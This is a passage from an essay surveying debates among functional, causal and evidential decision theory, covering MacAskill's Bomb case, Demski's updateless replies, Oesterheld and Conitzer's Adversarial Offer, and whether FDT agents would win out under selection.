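CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the bomb. It reasons that if its procedure returns "left" in this situation, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and kept the box empty, which saves $100. The only downside is a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. For that chance to outweigh $100, death would have to be worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

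MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the best one. FDT violates this principle because it sometimes recommends a worse option, and he considers that recommendation much less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory, replied in the comments. He judges a policy by its expected utility before the agent sees anything, using the probabilities that define the problem. By that standard, taking the left-hand box is an excellent bet that went wrong. He compares MacAskill to a gambler who loses at odds of a trillion trillion to one and then complains that the bet was irrational.

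However, the gambler has already lost his money, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take the other box. Demski can answer that an agent who would change its mind here was never making the bet, since the predictor would have foreseen this. That is true, but it gives an agent facing the bomb no reason to take it unless what would have happened in other circumstances already matters to its choice.

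MacAskill also argued that judging by earlier probabilities makes agents ignore what they learn. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. Your earlier beliefs favour avocado. Demski replied that the best policy, even by your earlier beliefs, is to taste both and then choose the one you like better. An updateless agent therefore orders hummus. It departs from ordinary updating in cases such as Bomb, where a predictor's forecast of its response affects what happens.

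Another commenter thinks Bomb is ambiguous because MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, it took the free box, so a real agent who sees a bomb knows the predictor made a mistake, and an updateless agent will also pay the $100. If the simulation did see a bomb, anyone who sees one might be the simulation. A person who cares only about themselves should still pay, since paying saves their life if they are real and doesn't matter to them if they are the simulation. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Many humans may be selfish in this way, which could partly explain why they find FDT's advice absurd.

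Apart from Bomb, MacAskill doubts that FDT delivers the results its defenders claim. A predictor might do better than chance just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so an FDT agent would presumably treat the link between its choice and her prediction as a mere correlation and take both boxes. Demski agreed that FDT seems to take both boxes more often than he would like, though he isn't sure that taking one box is right when the predictor's methods are so crude.

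If a blackmailer chooses targets by their wealth or nationality, a target's decision to refuse doesn't affect whether they get a letter, so an FDT agent has no reason to expect better treatment than a CDT agent. How much FDT agents gain from refusing therefore depends on how closely real threateners model their victims' reasoning.

MacAskill also questions whether there is any fact about which procedure a physical system is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours shows none, and vice versa. It could be computing the negative of each sum, or the same sums as ours in a different notation. Demski calls this a big challenge for FDT, but he thinks anyone who explains minds in terms of computation needs to answer it too.

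### Opponents that beat any given theory

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* makes a more general objection to the argument from results. It uses the game in which two players each name a whole number of dollars and get what they named if the total is at most $10. It considers what an arbitrary agent X does against a rock with "$9" painted on it.

1. If X always names $1 against the rock, consider the game "play against X". When X plays it, both players are in the same position, so X averages at most $5. The rock gets $9.
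2. If X sometimes names more than $1 against the rock, consider the game "play against the rock". X gets nothing on those occasions, so it averages less than $1. An agent that always names $1 gets $1 every time.

In either case, some other player does better than X. This blocks the common defence that LDT can't lose to a better theory because it could always copy that theory's behaviour. An LDT agent that turns itself into a $9 rock gains nothing, because its LDT opponent yields only to natural rocks.

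Some commenters objected that such an opponent isn't a fair test because it treats the same demand differently depending on who makes it and why. The post's author replied that playing against a copy of yourself is a perfectly reasonable problem, and that excluding it is like calling the hare the best racer in a tortoise-only race because it can beat all the tortoises. Another commenter compared the proof to praising a lottery ticket as more rational because it won.

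The definition of fairness helps to separate the two cases. Playing against the rock is fair, because the payoff depends only on the number the agent names. A theory that does best in every fair problem must therefore name $1 against a natural rock, which puts it in the first case. Its defenders then have to call the game against a copy of itself unfair, which they can do consistently because the copy responds to the other player's history as well as its behaviour. But then bargaining between LDT agents is not among the problems in which FDT is supposed to win. The argument from results can support FDT in problems with predictors who adapt to it, but it gives little evidence of how FDT agents would do against each other.

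### Boxes that a causal decision theorist buys at a loss

When a CDT agent loses to a blackmailer, defenders of CDT can say that the agent made the best of a bad situation. That defense doesn't work if the agent could have kept all its money by doing nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct such a case, which they call Adversarial Offer, in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*.

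A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer can take one of them or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys, it contains the $3 with probability 0.25, so he loses 25 cents on average:

$$0.25 \times \$3 - \$1 = -\$0.25.$$

EDT and FDT agents buy nothing. A CDT agent treats the boxes' contents as fixed when deciding whether to buy. The seller expected the agent to buy at most one box, so at least one contains money, and the agent's probabilities for the boxes being full must add up to at least 1. The agent must therefore think at least one box has a probability of ½ or more of being full, and buying that box seems to be worth at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50. The agent buys it, but after paying agrees with the seller that the box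 is probably empty.

The seller doesn't have to be very good at predicting. If she is right 55% of the time and uses prizes of $2.10, the buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average.

An extra step turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. He can't bind himself to refuse on Tuesday, and he expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. He therefore pays, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

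In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent changes its mind about binding itself because the predictor has acted in the meantime. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. The agent disagrees with itself only because it treats its present choice differently from its future ones.

They consider several ways to defend CDT. One is to say that a rational buyer would be unpredictable, for instance because he would toss a coin. If the seller couldn't foresee the result, the buyer would gain 50 cents on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box that looks better, and a seller who can see the buyer toss a coin could empty both boxes in response. Also, anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict what it will buy.

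Causal decision theorists could also modify CDT. If the buyer follows the policy he would have chosen on Monday, he keeps his 20 cents. But the original version has only one decision, so he still buys a box there. Another option is to let him consider several probability distributions and judge each act by the one that is worst for it. Each box might then be the empty one, so he buys neither, and he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that CDT needs a change at least as substantial as this one.

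Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that the argument refutes only a crude version of CDT, in which the agent relies on the beliefs it had before it started deliberating. He thinks an act must still look best at the moment of choosing it. A buyer about to take one box realises that the money is probably in the other. If he is about to buy nothing, he realises that both boxes are probably full. He should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and does better than an EDT agent.

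If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz is inclined to say that not buying is then better, but he could understand someone who thought rationality gave no guidance here. On this defence, the CDT agent doesn't have to buy a box, but it is left without clear advice about a simple purchase.

Yudkowsky and Soares find a similar fault in CDT in a case where the loss is much bigger. Death has perfectly predicted which of two cities a man will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. The man can pay $1 for a truly random coin that gives him a 50% chance of escaping. A CDT agent declines because it treats Death's location as independent of its own choice. It therefore thinks one of the cities already offers at least a 50% chance of survival, just as the buyer thinks one of the boxes is probably full.

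Schwarz finds a case from Dmitri Gallow more puzzling than the seller's boxes. You take one of three boxes arranged in a circle and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects you to end up with, $100 in the next one and a debt of $100 in the one after that. If you expect to keep your box, the next one seems to hold $100. If you expect to swap, your present box seems to hold the debt and the next one nothing. Either way, swapping looks $40 better after the fee, so a CDT agent always swaps and usually ends up $60 poorer, while an agent that keeps its first box usually breaks even.

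Schwarz accepts that CDT recommends the swap. He compares the case to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts a debt in the first box for CDT agents and leaves it empty for EDT agents. This is the old reply that predictors treat CDT agents badly, and it will convince only people who already accept it.

These cases weaken the claim that CDT agents lose only when somebody has already left them with bad options. They don't favour FDT over EDT, since agents following either theory refuse the seller's boxes.

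### Whether such agents would win out

Some defenders of FDT use the argument from results to predict that FDT agents will accumulate more resources than CDT agents and eventually replace them. DiGiovanni is sympathetic to taking one box but rejects this prediction. An FDT agent maximizes expected utility as FDT calculates it. This is true by definition, so we can't infer from it who will end up with more money.

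Anyone arguing that FDT agents will get richer has to identify gains that CDT agents can't also get. DiGiovanni argues that CDT agents can commit in advance to resisting exploitation and to taking one box in future problems. Suppose a market will offer Alice and Bob one of two trades with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other the reverse happens. Logical decision theorists would agree to accept whichever trade comes up, but two CDT agents could make a binding agreement to do the same. DiGiovanni adds that under certain assumptions, some reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, can only settle on taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Selection could therefore favour CDT-like behaviour in some settings.

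A commenter asked whether CDT agents who make all these commitments have in effect adopted LDT. DiGiovanni replied that they act like LDT agents only where the commitment causes others to treat them better. In his example, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An LDT agent pays on tails even if it had no chance to commit beforehand, and DiGiovanni thinks selection would work against agents that do this.

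That seems wrong if many agents play with separate coins and the predictor reads each one's policy. Agents who would pay then average $4,950 and agents who would refuse get nothing, whether or not anyone made a commitment. DiGiovanni's better example is bargainers who can't see each other's policies before choosing their own. If nobody can see a bargainer's modest demand, it doesn't lead the others to demand less, so selection is unlikely to favour it.

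His argument also assumes that CDT agents can commit in time. In Retro Blackmail they can't, so agents built to refuse do better. Which theory would spread therefore depends on how often agents meet predictors with old information about them and how often they meet extortionists who would strike regardless, and nobody has measured either.

### What each side has to accept

MacAskill offers causal decision theorists a way to accept the practical lessons without changing their theory. He separates the standard for whether an act is right from the procedure an agent should use to decide. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win does better by following advice such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT can be the right standard for both acts and dispositions. A causal decision theorist can then say, much as Parfit did, that the disposition to refuse blackmail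 is rational even though the refusals themselves are not.

A drawback of this view is that the correct theory may be one you wouldn't want your family to follow. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this. They think anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter had adopted FDT, and would find it strange to hide textbooks from her in case she learned the correct theory and did worse. MacAskill replies that the theory he would want her to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. In practice he would want her to use simple rules of thumb, since nobody can carry out the calculations these theories require.

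Demski shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a correct theory should endorse its own use. He thinks the best procedure, the best policy and the best act should go together. A causal decision theorist has to give up that idea, and must also either accept buying the seller's boxes or adopt a version of CDT that forbids it.

Defenders of FDT keep a unified account, but they must accept that an agent should choose the box with the bomb. The improbability of the situation doesn't help them, because FDT still advises the agent to burn if it arises. They must also accept that "FDT agents do best" means best on average, by the probabilities that held before anyone saw a letter or a bomb. Someone who thinks a choice should be judged by what it can still change has no reason to accept that measure, even if agents who refuse threats end up much richer.
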